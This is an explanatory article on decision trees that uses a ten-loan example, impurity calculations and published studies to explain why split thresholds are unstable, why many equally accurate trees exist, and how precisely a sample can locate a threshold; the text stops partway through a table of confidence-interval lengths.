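# Unstable split thresholds and the Rashomon effect in decision trees: why equally accurate trees can explain the same data differently

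## What a decision tree is and what it is said to explain

A decision tree is a model that predicts an outcome by putting each case through a short series of yes/no questions, such as "is income at most 41,500?", and giving the same prediction to every case that ends at the same point. James Morgan and John Sonquist proposed the first method for fitting such trees in 1963, for survey data. The modern form comes from CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, and from Ross Quinlan's programs ID3 (1986) and C4.5 (1993). Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, traces this history and says the method succeeded partly because people without statistical training can read a tree.

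Because decision trees are easy to read, they appeal to lenders, doctors and courts, who may have to justify a prediction. But a tree's questions and cut-offs are harder to interpret as an account of what drives the outcome than its readability suggests. A small change in the data can produce a very different tree, which statisticians call instability. Many different trees also usually predict about equally well on the same data, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

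### A tree for ten loans

Suppose a bank has records of ten past loans. It knows two things about each borrower, income and the share of income that went on debt payments, and it knows whether the borrower repaid. (The numbers are invented.)

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands a year) | 18 | 22 | 25 | 31 | 34 | 38 | 45 | 52 | 60 | 75 |
| Debt payments (% of income) | 40 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 | 42 | 37 | 38 |
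| Outcome | default | default | repaid | default | repaid | default | repaid | repaid | repaid | repaid |

Here is a tree that fits them:

- Is income at most 41.5?
  - No: predict "repays".
  - Yes: are debt payments at most 25%?
    - Yes: predict "repays".
    - No: predict "defaults".

Income and debt are the *features*. Each question is a *split*, which sends a case left or right, and the number in it (41.5 or 25) is the *threshold*. The three end points are *leaves*. The longest path from top to bottom passes through two splits, so the tree has a *depth* of two. Its *structure* consists of the features it uses, their order and the thresholds.

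On a chart with income on one axis and debt on the other, the tree divides the chart into three rectangles, one per leaf. The prediction is constant inside each rectangle and can change only at an edge.

### How a greedy method grows a tree

CART builds a tree from the top down. It starts with all the cases in one group, scores every possible split of that group, keeps the best one, and repeats this in each of the two new groups. It never revises an earlier split, which is why computer scientists call the method greedy.

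Only a few thresholds are worth scoring. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* describes the usual method: sort the cases by the feature and take the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values. Ten different incomes give nine candidates. If the cases on both sides of a gap all have the same outcome, no threshold in that gap can give the best score, so the gap between 18 and 22, with a default on each side, can be skipped.

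The usual score is Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. If p_k is the share of the group with outcome k, the impurity is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over all outcomes. With two outcomes this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share with one of them. It is 0 when every case in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when the group divides evenly. Gini impurity is also the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different outcomes.

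Four of the ten borrowers defaulted, so the impurity of the whole group is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Now take the candidate "income at most 41.5". Six borrowers go left, of whom four defaulted, and that group has an impurity of 2 × 4/6 × 2/6 = 0.444. Four go right, all of whom repaid, for an impurity of 0. The score of the split is the average of the two, weighted by group size: 0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.267. The same arithmetic for all nine income thresholds gives:

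| Income threshold | 20 | 23.5 | 28 | 32.5 | 36 | 41.5 | 48.5 | 56 | 67.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity after the split | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.419 | 0.317 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.343 | 0.400 | 0.444 |
| Borrowers misclassified | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The best threshold on debt, 43.5%, scores 0.300. The tree therefore splits first on income at 41.5. The right-hand group is already pure. In the left-hand group, "debt payments at most 25%" separates the two borrowers who repaid from the four who defaulted, and the tree is complete.

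One reason to score splits by impurity rather than by errors is that splits with the same number of errors can differ in how well they separate the classes. In the bottom row of the table, three thresholds tie at two errors each, although the split at 41.5 leaves a group of four that needs no further splitting. Louppe gives an example with ten cases, two in one class and eight in the other. Every available split leaves the larger class in the majority on both sides, so no split removes an error, and a method that counted errors would stop. Yet one split isolates five cases of the same class and lowers the Gini impurity from 0.32 to 0.24, while the worst lowers it only to 0.317.

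A tree must stop splitting a group when the group is pure or when all its cases have identical features. Analysts usually also limit growth by setting a maximum depth, a minimum number of cases in a leaf, or a minimum drop in impurity.

### Training error, test error and penalised error

Those limits are needed because a tree can fit its own data too well. *Training error* is the share of the cases used to build the tree that the tree gets wrong. Louppe proves that splitting a leaf can never raise training error, and if no two cases have identical features, it reaches zero once every leaf holds a single case. *Test error* is the error rate on new cases from the same source. Analysts estimate it by holding some data back, often 30%, or by cross-validation, in which each portion of the data is held back in turn. The loan tree has a training error of zero, but with only ten borrowers, this is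 little evidence of how well it would classify new ones.

A common remedy is to charge for size. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, score a tree by

penalised error = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where λ (lambda) is a price per leaf that the analyst sets. At λ = 0.05 the loan tree scores 0 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The tree that stops after the income split misclassifies two of the ten and scores 0.2 + 0.10 = 0.30, and a single leaf that predicts "repays" for everyone scores 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. At any λ above 0.2 the single leaf becomes the best of the three. The price therefore decides how much structure the analyst will see, and nothing in the formula says what it should be. In practice people choose it by cross-validation.

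CART's pruning step uses the same kind of calculation. After growing a large tree, it calculates how much error each branch saves per extra leaf, cuts the branch that saves least, and repeats until every remaining branch saves enough error to justify its extra leaves. (The version in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses impurity instead of the error share.) Louppe finds that for single trees, pruning usually works better than stopping growth early, because a poor-looking split may have good splits beneath it. But pruning can only remove branches, so a bad first split stays at the top of every pruned tree that still has any splits.

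### Greedy trees and optimal trees

The first split can be a bad one. For example, a lender's borrowers might default whenever they have exactly one of two traits and repay otherwise, with equal numbers having both traits, neither, only the first and only the second. Splitting on either trait leaves two groups in which half the borrowers default. The impurity stays at 0.5, so C4.5, which stops when no split brings any gain, would return a single leaf that is wrong half the time. A tree with four leaves would classify every borrower correctly.

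An *optimal* tree is one proven to have the lowest penalised error of all possible trees. Finding one is NP-hard, and there are very many trees to search. Hu and colleagues count about 941 million trees of depth up to three with only 20 yes/no features. At depth four, *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of about 8.4 × 10^18.

Exact methods search such spaces by ruling out most trees without examining them. Suppose the best tree so far has a penalised error of 0.15, and the search reaches a half-built tree with four leaves, with a penalty of λ = 0.01 per leaf. If the leaves that are already final misclassify 12% of the cases, any completed version will score at least 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, so the search discards them all at once. The experiments in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) show that a proof of optimality is useful even when the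 greedy tree is good, because without it nobody could tell whether CART's tree was close to the best for its number of leaves.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the two kinds of tree, covering 109 datasets. Under the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on new data than greedy ones by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, the greedy algorithm CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. The main disadvantage of greedy trees is therefore their size, which makes them harder to read.

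### Binarisation

Most exact methods accept only yes/no features, so a numeric feature such as income must first be converted into a set of yes/no features, a step called *binarisation*. The complete version, described in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), makes one yes/no feature for every midpoint between neighbouring values. The ten loans yield nine for income and nine for debt. Real datasets yield far more. Heile and colleagues count 27,237 for Adult, a standard census dataset, and about 1.5 million for another dataset, Helena.

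Researchers therefore usually keep only some of the thresholds. Van der Linden and colleagues cut each numerical feature at ten quantiles (points that divide the cases into groups of equal size). McTavish and colleagues first fit a large ensemble of trees, collect the thresholds it uses, and remove the least useful ones until the ensemble's training performance starts to drop.

The choice of thresholds affects what "optimal" means. If the bank allowed only the median of each feature as a threshold, 36 for income and 37.5% for debt, the best possible tree for the ten loans would misclassify two borrowers and have a penalised error of 0.35 at λ = 0.05, compared with 0.15 when all thresholds are allowed. A search could correctly prove that tree optimal, but only among trees built from those two cut-offs. Heile and colleagues, whose method handles every threshold, found on real data that coarse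 binarisation can miss many good trees and some important features.

### Three things people mean by "the tree explains"

Sometimes the phrase means that the tree shows how this particular model reaches its predictions. A borrower with an income of 30 and debt payments of 45% gets the prediction "defaults" because 30 is at most 41.5 and 45 is more than 25. If the debt payments were 20%, the prediction would be "repays". This explanation is complete and exact by construction, whether or not the tree is accurate. scikit-learn's user guide *Decision Trees* calls a tree a "white box" in this sense, because its results follow from simple logic. The one practical limit is size. Van der Linden and colleagues saw CART grow trees with up to tens of thousands of nodes on large datasets, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

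People also mean that the tree shows which features and cut-offs matter for predicting the outcome. That is a claim about borrowers in general, and it can be false even when the model predicts well. The two meanings are easy to confuse. The same scikit-learn guide says in one sentence that understanding a tree's structure gives insight into how it makes predictions, and that this is important for understanding "the important features in the data".

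There is direct evidence that a tree's splits are an unsafe guide to the data. Quinlan added ten numerical and ten categorical features of pure noise to each of twenty datasets, and the error of the C4.5 trees of the time rose by 12% on average because the program kept splitting on noise. A numerical feature with many distinct values offers many thresholds, and one of them will often look good by luck. He then corrected the program by penalizing the choice of threshold, which removed most of the damage. Van der Linden and colleagues ran a cleaner test on artificial data generated from known trees with eight leaves. Given enough cases, CART predicted perfectly, but its tree had eleven leaves and so three splits that the process behind the data didn't need. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, explicitly distinguish a variable's importance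 to one model from its importance to the dataset.

The most ambitious meaning of "explain" is that the tree shows how the outcome comes about in the world. Louppe describes one aim of machine learning as finding out which variables "drive the phenomenon", a phrase that suggests causation. On this reading, the loan tree implies that raising a borrower's income from 40 to 43 would make default less likely. The ten records cannot support that. Perhaps irregular work leads to both low incomes and missed payments. A one-off rise in pay would then change the prediction but not the risk. Xin and colleagues are more careful about causes. They suggest that an analyst who has a causal hypothesis might look among the near-optimal trees for one that agrees with it, so that the hypothesis comes from outside the fitting process.

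The questions about unstable thresholds and rival trees concern the claims about prediction and causes. If next year's loans produced a tree that split first on debt, each tree would still describe its own predictions exactly, but the bank would have to decide which tree, if either, was informative about borrowers.

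## Why different thresholds fit equally well and classify nearby cases differently

The loan tree splits first at an income of 41.5, but no borrower in the data earned between 38 and 45, so a threshold of 39 or 44 would have sorted the ten borrowers the same way. In every tree, a numerical threshold can move within a gap like this without changing how the data is sorted. A simpler example shows how the choice of threshold affects new cases.

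### Exact ties

Suppose eight people answer a yes/no question. Those aged 22, 25, 31 and 34 answer no, and those aged 46, 49, 57 and 63 answer yes. The rule "predict no if age is at most t, otherwise yes" classifies all eight correctly for every t from 34 up to, but not including, 46. All these thresholds split the eight people the same way, so they give the same Gini impurity and penalised error, and the data provide no reason to choose 36 over 45.

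A program has to return a single threshold, usually the midpoint of the gap, which here is 40. If the data included a ninth person, aged 43, who answered no, the gap would narrow to 43–46 and the midpoint would move to 44.5. The new tree would predict no for somebody aged 42, for whom the first tree predicted yes.

Methods that search for optimal trees must also choose where in a gap to put each threshold. *Quant-BnB* (Mazumder, Meng and Wang, 2022) searches only the midpoints, because any two thresholds in the same gap send every training case the same way. *RS-ORT* (Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua, 2025), which fits trees that predict a number instead of a class, allows only thresholds that occur as values in the data, which puts the threshold at an edge of the gap. Neither restriction increases training error, but a proof that a tree is optimal does not determine what it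 should predict for new cases that fall inside a gap.

Statistical software also varies in where it places the threshold within the gap. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, checked eleven R packages. Five, including rpart and randomForest, used the midpoint. Five others, including xgboost and ranger, used the lower edge of the gap, and evtree used the upper edge. One of the lower-edge packages was a version of C4.5, although Quinlan describes C4.5's candidate thresholds as midpoints. For the eight people above, an analyst in 2016 could have got a threshold of 34, 40 or 46, depending on the package.

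Galili and Meilijson also worked out which convention is best when the outcome switches at a sharp cut-off and the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every threshold in the gap then fits the data equally well, so if all cut-offs were equally plausible beforehand, the midpoint has the smallest expected distance from the true one. With n cases, a threshold at either edge misclassifies about 1/n of new cases, and the midpoint about half that. This comes to roughly 9% against 4% for ten cases, and 0.9% against 0.4% for a hundred.

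They tested this on 35,000 daily weather records from Australia, in which a day counts as rainy if more than about 1.1 mm fell. In random samples of ten days, the lower edge of the gap averaged 0.40 mm and the upper edge 4.89 mm. A threshold at the midpoint misclassified 4.2% of all days, compared with 6.1% at the lower edge and 6.4% at the upper edge. With samples of a hundred days, the edges averaged 0.93 and 1.31 mm, and all three error rates fell below 0.6%.

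The midpoint is a sensible default but still a convention. *Splitting matters* also shows that rescaling a feature, for example by taking logarithms, can change how a tree classifies new cases that fall in a gap, contrary to a common belief. Training cases are unaffected because their order stays the same. If the gap runs from 2 to 10, the midpoint is 6. If the analyst squares the feature first, the midpoint of 4 and 100 is 52, which corresponds to about 7.2 on the original scale, so a case at 7 changes sides. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) adds that midpoints can favour either the rarer or the more common outcome, depending on how the data arise.

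Two separate gaps can also tie. Suppose the people aged 34 and 46 had each given the opposite answer. Thresholds of 32.5 and 47.5 would then each misclassify one person and leave a Gini impurity of 0.2, while 40, the midpoint between the two groups, would misclassify two people and leave 0.375. A typical program scans the thresholds from low to high and replaces its current best only when it finds a strictly better one, so it would return 32.5. A program that also accepted equal scores would return 47.5 and give everyone aged between 33 and 47 the opposite prediction. When features tie, two scikit-learn runs on the same data can return different trees unless the user fixes the random seed, because scikit-learn examines the features in random order at each split.

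### Near ties

Larger samples have narrower gaps, so exact ties matter less, but thresholds in neighbouring gaps can be almost as good as the best one. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) proves that moving a threshold past k training cases changes the lowest achievable number of errors by at most k. If one threshold leads to 12 more errors than the best tree so far, the paper's algorithm skips every threshold within 12 cases of it, because none of them can beat that tree.

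That limit is the worst case. Close to the best threshold, the fit changes much more slowly. To see why, let p(x) be the density of the feature, so that a narrow strip of width δ next to x holds a share of about p(x)δ of all cases. Let f(x) be the probability that a case with value x is a "yes", and suppose f rises smoothly with x. The tree predicts "no" up to the threshold and "yes" above it.

At the threshold d with the lowest error, f(d) = 1/2. If f(d) were higher, most cases just below d would be "yes", and moving the threshold down would correct more predictions than it made wrong. If f(d) were lower, moving the threshold up would reduce the error.

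Now move the threshold from d to d + δ. The cases in the strip between the two values flip, meaning that their prediction changes, here from "yes" to "no". Their share is about p(d)δ. A case at x in the strip used to be wrong with probability 1 − f(x) and is now wrong with probability f(x), so its chance of error rises by 2f(x) − 1. This increase is zero at d and grows to about 2f′(d)δ at the far side of the strip, where f′(d) is the slope of f at d. The average increase over the strip is half of that, f′(d)δ. Multiplying by the share of cases in the strip gives

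share of predictions that flip ≈ p(d)δ,

added error ≈ f′(d)p(d)δ².

For small shifts, δ² is much smaller than δ, so a threshold can move far enough to flip many predictions while the error rate hardly changes.

For example, suppose the feature is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so p is 1 everywhere on it, and f is a logistic (S-shaped) curve that passes through 1/2 at 0.5 with a slope of 1. The best threshold is 0.5, with an error rate of 28.3%. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

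| New threshold | Predictions that flip | Added error (percentage points) | Expected extra errors in 1,000 test cases | Standard deviation of the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 5% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 20% | 3.9 | 39 | 14 |

The last column shows how much the difference in errors between the two thresholds varies by chance from one test set to another. The thresholds 0.50 and 0.55 disagree on about 50 of 1,000 test cases, and exactly one of them is right on each. The difference in errors therefore behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in 50 nearly fair coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. The expected difference is only 2.5 errors, so the worse threshold would make fewer errors in about a third of such test sets. An analyst would need around 32,000 test cases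 for the expected difference to reach two standard deviations.

The calculation assumes that f changes gradually near d. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at d, as in Galili and Meilijson's setting, every flipped prediction is a new error, and the added error is p(d)δ, which is proportional to δ rather than δ². The steeper f is at d, the narrower the range of thresholds that fit almost equally well.

Real data also contain near ties between thresholds. Under the same size limit, Brita and colleagues found that trees optimised over every possible threshold were on average only 0.7% more accurate on new data than optimal trees restricted to a coarse set of thresholds. Their gain over CART was 5%, so fine placement of the thresholds contributed little compared with choosing all the splits jointly. Quinlan tested this more directly by changing only the formula that C4.5 used to choose the threshold within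 a feature, which shifted the thresholds slightly. Across twenty datasets, the average error hardly changed. Results on individual datasets did change, and on one of them, a set of breast cancer records, the trees became about a fifth larger.

The number of cases that change class depends on how many lie near the threshold, which the usual scores ignore. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives an example with ten points on a plane. A horizontal split classifies 80% of them correctly, but the points lie so close to the line that a small shift in each one can reduce its accuracy to zero. A vertical split classifies at least 70% correctly under any shift of that size. A greedy method scoring the original points would choose the horizontal split.

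### Splits deeper in a tree

A split below the top of a tree applies to only some of the cases, so its threshold can vary more. In the loan tree, the question about debt payments applies to the six borrowers with incomes of at most 41.5. Their debt payments are 10, 15, 35, 40, 45 and 50% of income. Any threshold from 15 up to 35 separates those who repaid from those who defaulted, and the tree's threshold of 25 is the midpoint of that range. Another borrower has debt payments of 20%, which is within the range, but has an income of 45 and so goes down the other branch.

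Nakamura and Sakurada (2022), in *Simplification of Forest Classifiers and Regressors by Sharing Branching Conditions*, used this slack to compress forests, collections of trees that predict by voting or averaging. For each split, they calculated the range in which its threshold could move without changing the path of any training case. They then moved thresholds within these ranges to make as many as possible coincide. In random forests, whose trees each grow from a random resample of the data, the number of distinct splits fell to a median of 18.1% of the original across 21 datasets, and accuracy on held-out data dropped by no more than 1%. Gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, had less slack, and the number of distinct splits fell only to 85.9% of the original.

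When a threshold high in the tree moves, the cases that cross it go to a different subtree, where different tests apply. Suppose the loan tree's income threshold moves from 41.5 to 44. A borrower with an income of 43 and debt payments of 45% was previously classified as "repays" without a debt check. Now the tree also checks debt, and the prediction becomes "defaults". A borrower with the same income and debt payments of 20% takes the new path too but is still classified as "repays". The share of predictions that flip is therefore p(d)δ multiplied by the share of crossing cases on which the two subtrees disagree.

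The argument about added error also applies to a split with subtrees below it, if the subtrees stay fixed. At the best threshold, the left and right subtrees have equal error rates on cases whose value is at the threshold, since otherwise a small move would reduce the error. If these rates change smoothly with the value x, the added error again grows with δ². The bound from Brita and colleagues holds even when the search rebuilds both subtrees after each move.

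These choices multiply with each split. For a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples with eight features, Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues calculate that a tree with three splits can combine features and thresholds in up to 139 billion ways, even when each gap between neighbouring data values counts as only one threshold. Exact methods for listing the good trees therefore have to handle many that differ only slightly in their thresholds.

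### Whether the flipped cases were coin tosses anyway

These flips have little effect on accuracy in a tree with one split at the error-minimising threshold. About half the cases at that threshold are "yes", so neither prediction is much better than a guess. In the logistic example, the cases between 0.50 and 0.55 are "yes" with a probability between 50% and 55%. But this argument relies on several conditions that often fail.

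The tree may not have used all the relevant information. The probability f(x) describes the cases that share one value of one feature, and those cases can differ in other ways. For example, half the people at an age threshold might have a trait that makes "yes" 90% likely, while "yes" is only 10% likely for the other half. Together they are "yes" half the time, so their outcomes look like coin tosses to a tree that splits only on age. A tree that split on the trait would classify 90% of them correctly. The uncertainty here comes from the tree's choice of feature, and for each of these people one of the two predictions is clearly better.

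The argument also assumes that the method chose the threshold to minimise errors. CART minimises impurity instead, which can give a different threshold. If f is smooth and the two leaves have "yes" shares of a and b, the threshold with the lowest Gini impurity lies where f equals (a + b)/2, which is 1/2 only when a and b add up to 1.

The threshold with the lowest Gini impurity can misclassify considerably more people than another threshold. Suppose the data contain three age groups of equal size, and the "yes" share is 30% among people under 40, 60% among those in their forties, and 100% among those aged 50 or over. A split at 40 leaves an impurity of 0.353 and misclassifies 23% of people. A split at 50 leaves an impurity of 0.330 and misclassifies 30%. CART would choose 50 and predict "no" for everyone in their forties, although most of them are "yes". Moving the threshold from 50 to 48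 would change the prediction for people aged 48 and 49 from "no", which is wrong for 60% of them, to "yes", which is wrong for 40%.

Many users also read the probability at the leaf, which a tree calculates as the share of "yes" cases there. In the logistic example, a case at 0.52 has a true probability of 52%, but the tree gives it 72% if the threshold is 0.50 and 31% if the threshold is 0.55. A lender who sets interest rates from these numbers would offer the same person very different terms. The difference in probability matters even when the predicted class does not change. If an outcome is rare and the two leaves have shares of 5% and 25%, both predict "no", but crossing the threshold multiplies the predicted risk by five.

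Finally, when leaves are small, the chosen threshold can land far from the point where f is 1/2, and the next section covers how far. Trees grown until every leaf is pure make many splits near the bottom that each rest on a handful of cases. The outcome may also change sharply. If the true rule in the age example were "yes from 45 onwards", the person aged 42 would be a definite "no", and the first tree's threshold of 40 would misclassify that person.

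### Soft thresholds

One way to reduce these jumps is to let a case near the threshold count on both sides. In a soft decision tree, each split gives a case a weight for the right-hand branch,

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − t))),

where t is the threshold and k sets how sharp the transition is. The left-hand branch gets the rest. At the threshold itself, each branch gets half. Far from the threshold, one branch gets nearly all the weight, and as k grows the split turns into an ordinary hard one. The weight of a whole path is the product of the weights along it. A soft tree then either averages the predictions of all its leaves, using the path weights, or takes the leaf with the largest weight.

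In the tree for the eight people, the left leaf contains only "no" answers and the right leaf only "yes" answers. If the threshold moves from 40 to 41, a hard tree changes the probability of "yes" for someone aged 40.5 from 100% to 0%. A soft tree that averages its leaves, with k = 0.5 per year of age, changes it from 56% to 44%. The more likely class still flips, because blending cannot remove the boundary between two classes, but the soft tree's probability reflects how close the case is to the threshold.

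In deeper trees, soft splits can also prevent some flips. Suppose noise in one threshold puts a case slightly on the wrong side, so the correct branch gets a weight of 0.45. If two later splits on the correct path each give the case 0.95, that path's weight is 0.45 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.41. On the wrong branch, where the case fits no path well, the best path might get 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.20. The correct leaf still has the larger weight, whereas a hard tree would have irreversibly sent the case down the wrong branch.

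Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM*, measured how noisy thresholds affect accuracy. They were designing a memory chip that stores each threshold as a voltage, and such voltages drift. In simulations based on measurements of their chip, they trained hard and soft trees of depth 20 to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then added random errors to the thresholds, uniform between −0.1 and +0.1 volts (about 10% of the range). Without noise, the hard tree classified 88.3% of the digits correctly and the soft tree 91.3%. Noise lowered the hard tree's accuracy by 45.3 percentage points and the soft tree's by 0.6.

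Voting among many hard trees helped only partly. In a second test, with trees of depth 16 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 volts, a single hard tree lost 46.4 points and a random forest lost 24.3, while the soft tree lost 1.7 and the soft forest 0.3. Noise in the data had a similar but smaller effect. When Wen and colleagues replaced the pixel tested at the top of the tree with random values, the hard tree lost about 14 points and the soft tree 1.7.

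These losses are far larger than the derivation for a single threshold would suggest, partly because the noise hit all the thresholds at once and a digit can pass up to twenty of them. MNIST is also an extreme case. Most of its pixels are blank and have a value of exactly 0, so the density p is very high near a threshold close to 0. If a threshold of 0.05 drifts to −0.05, every image with a blank pixel at that position goes down the wrong branch. Something similar can happen in other data. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that on breast cancer data, trees trained to withstand small shifts in the features tended to avoid thresholds close to 0 and 1, the ends of the scale.

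The results were less dramatic on four tabular datasets, which covered electricity prices, bank marketing, credit card default and particle physics. Noise degraded soft forests less than hard ones on the physics data, but the two performed about equally well on the other three datasets, with or without noise.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the soft splits, because the soft trees were also more flexible models. Wen and colleagues started each soft tree from a trained hard tree and kept its structure. They then adjusted its thresholds by gradient descent, which improves a model in many small steps, and let the same split have a different threshold on each path that used it.

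Soft trees also give up some of the simplicity that makes trees attractive. A hard tree of depth 20 applies at most 20 tests to a case, while a soft tree evaluates every path, which in the MNIST trees meant more than 3,000. In a small tree, the weights of the other paths can be useful. When Wen and colleagues ran a small soft tree for breast cancer diagnosis on their chip, it classified 137 of 143 samples correctly. One of the six errors was a benign sample that the tree classified as malignant because of a large cell nucleus. A second path, which led to "benign", had almost the same weight, so a doctor could have seen from the output that the diagnosis was close.

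## How precisely a sample can locate a threshold

If the bank drew ten other loans from the same pool of borrowers, its tree would almost certainly split income at a value other than 41.5. Statisticians have to define the right threshold before they can measure how far an estimate tends to be from it.

### The best threshold for a whole population

Suppose an analyst had data on every case in the population instead of a sample. Let f(x) be the average outcome among cases with feature value x. For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 and 0, this is the probability of "yes", as in the previous section. A tree with one split approximates f with two constants, predicting L for cases up to the threshold and U for cases above it. The population's best threshold, d₀, gives the smallest average squared error when L and U take their best values. For a yes/no outcome, this squared error is half the Gini impurity,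 so d₀ is also the threshold CART would choose with unlimited data.

The best L and U are the average outcomes on the two sides. As the previous section noted, the curve passes halfway between them at the threshold, since otherwise a slightly different threshold would fit better:

f(d₀) = (L + U)/2.

This definition doesn't require the outcome to jump at the threshold. Suppose the risk of an illness rises in a straight line with age, and a study recruits people evenly between the ages of 20 and 80. The best threshold is 50. If the study instead recruits evenly between 40 and 80, the best threshold is 60, although the link between age and risk is the same. *Confidence Sets for Split Points in Decision Trees* (Banerjee and McKeague, 2007) therefore treats the one-split tree as a working model that condenses a smooth curve into three numbers.

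### The cube-root law

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, proved that the error of an estimated threshold shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of cases. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an average, whose error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2).

The rate is slow because the loss is nearly flat around the best threshold and the sample is noisy. In the previous section's logistic example, a threshold 0.10 away from the best one makes about 10 extra errors in 1,000 cases, and chance moves that number up or down by about 10, so 1,000 cases are barely enough to tell the two thresholds apart. Halving the distance to 0.05 takes eight times as much data, because the extra errors and the noise only reach the same size at 8,000 cases, where both are about 20.

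In general, moving the threshold a distance δ from its best value adds errors in proportion to nδ². The noise in the comparison comes only from the cases between the two thresholds and grows like √(nδ). The added errors and the noise are equal when δ is proportional to n^(−1/3). At smaller distances the noise is larger, so which threshold looks best depends mostly on chance.

The full result describes the distribution of the error as well as its size. If d̂ is the estimated threshold, then for large n

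n^(1/3)(d̂ − d₀) behaves like the value of t that maximises a·W(t) − b·t².

Here W represents the noise. It is a Brownian motion, a random path that starts at zero and wanders in both directions, like the running total of very many tiny coin tosses. The parabola b·t² is the loss of fit from moving away from the best threshold. The size of the noise is given by a² = σ²p(d₀), where σ² is the variance of the outcome among cases at the threshold and p(d₀) is the density of cases there. The location of the highest point follows Chernoff's distribution, which is bell-shaped but not normal, scaled by (a/b)^(2/3). Thresholds are harder to locate when outcomes are noisy, when few cases lie nearby, or when the curve is shallow. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise increases the spread of the estimate by about 59%.

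Bühlmann and Yu's version of the theorem contained a mistake, which Banerjee and McKeague corrected. The original proof treated L and U as known, on the grounds that averages converge faster than thresholds. But a misplaced threshold also puts the wrong cases into both averages, so the estimates of L and U converge at the cube-root rate too. The rate for the threshold survives, but the parabola is shallower than Bühlmann and Yu thought. They had

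b₀ = |f′(d₀)|·p(d₀)/2,

and the correct value is

b = b₀ − (|U − L|·p(d₀)²/8) × (1/F + 1/(1 − F)),

where F is the share of cases at or below d₀. In the age example b is exactly half of b₀, so estimated thresholds vary 59% more than the original formula implied.

The law also makes some individual predictions unstable. Bühlmann and Yu call a prediction unstable if it doesn't settle on one value as the sample grows. For a case within about n^(−1/3) of the best threshold, the prediction can be either L or U depending on the sample, however large n is. A thousand times more data makes this band of unstable cases only ten times narrower. Later splits follow the same law, and each adds its own band, so a large tree is unstable over more of its range than a small one. If an eighth of the cases reach a later split, and the feature varies among them as it does in the whole population, the split's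 threshold is about twice as uncertain as it would be with all the cases.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Analysts often measure the uncertainty of a complicated estimate with the bootstrap. They draw n cases from the sample with replacement, recompute the estimate, repeat this many times, and look at the spread of the results. For thresholds, this spread misstates the uncertainty even in very large samples.

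Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, explain why the bootstrap fails here. The bootstrap treats the sample as the population. But the population's loss is smooth and looks like a parabola near its lowest point, whereas the sample's loss changes in steps at the data points, and its lowest point is partly due to noise. At the scale that matters, n^(−1/3), this roughness stays as large as the parabola however large the sample. The bootstrap therefore reproduces the noise term of the theorem correctly but gets the parabola wrong. They fix this by replacing the sample's loss with a parabola whose curvature the analyst estimates from the data.

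Subsampling is another way to avoid the problem. The analyst repeatedly draws m cases without replacement, with m much smaller than n, and finds the best threshold in each subsample. Each subsample is a genuine sample from the population, so its threshold varies around d₀ as the theorem describes, with an error of about m^(−1/3). The full-sample threshold is much closer to d₀, so it can stand in for the unknown value. The analyst then multiplies the spread of the subsample thresholds by (m/n)^(1/3), which halves it when n = 1,000 and m = 125. The method's weakness is that the result depends strongly on m, and Banerjee and McKeague recommend using the data to choose m.

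### How wide the intervals are

Banerjee and McKeague tested four kinds of 95% confidence interval on simulated data. The feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average outcome followed an S-shaped curve that rose steeply between about 0.2 and 0.8, and the best threshold was 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They drew 1,000 samples of each size.

Besides subsampling, they tried a Wald interval, which adds and subtracts a margin calculated from the limit theorem. The other two methods, RSS1 and RSS2, keep every threshold whose squared error is close to the lowest available. RSS1 re-estimates L and U for each threshold it compares. RSS2 holds them at the values that fit the threshold under test, so it depends on b₀ instead of the smaller b and is less likely to break down. The table gives the average length of each interval.

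| Cases | Subsampling | Wald | RSS1 | RSS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.326 | 0.231 | 0.273 | 0.345 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.198 |
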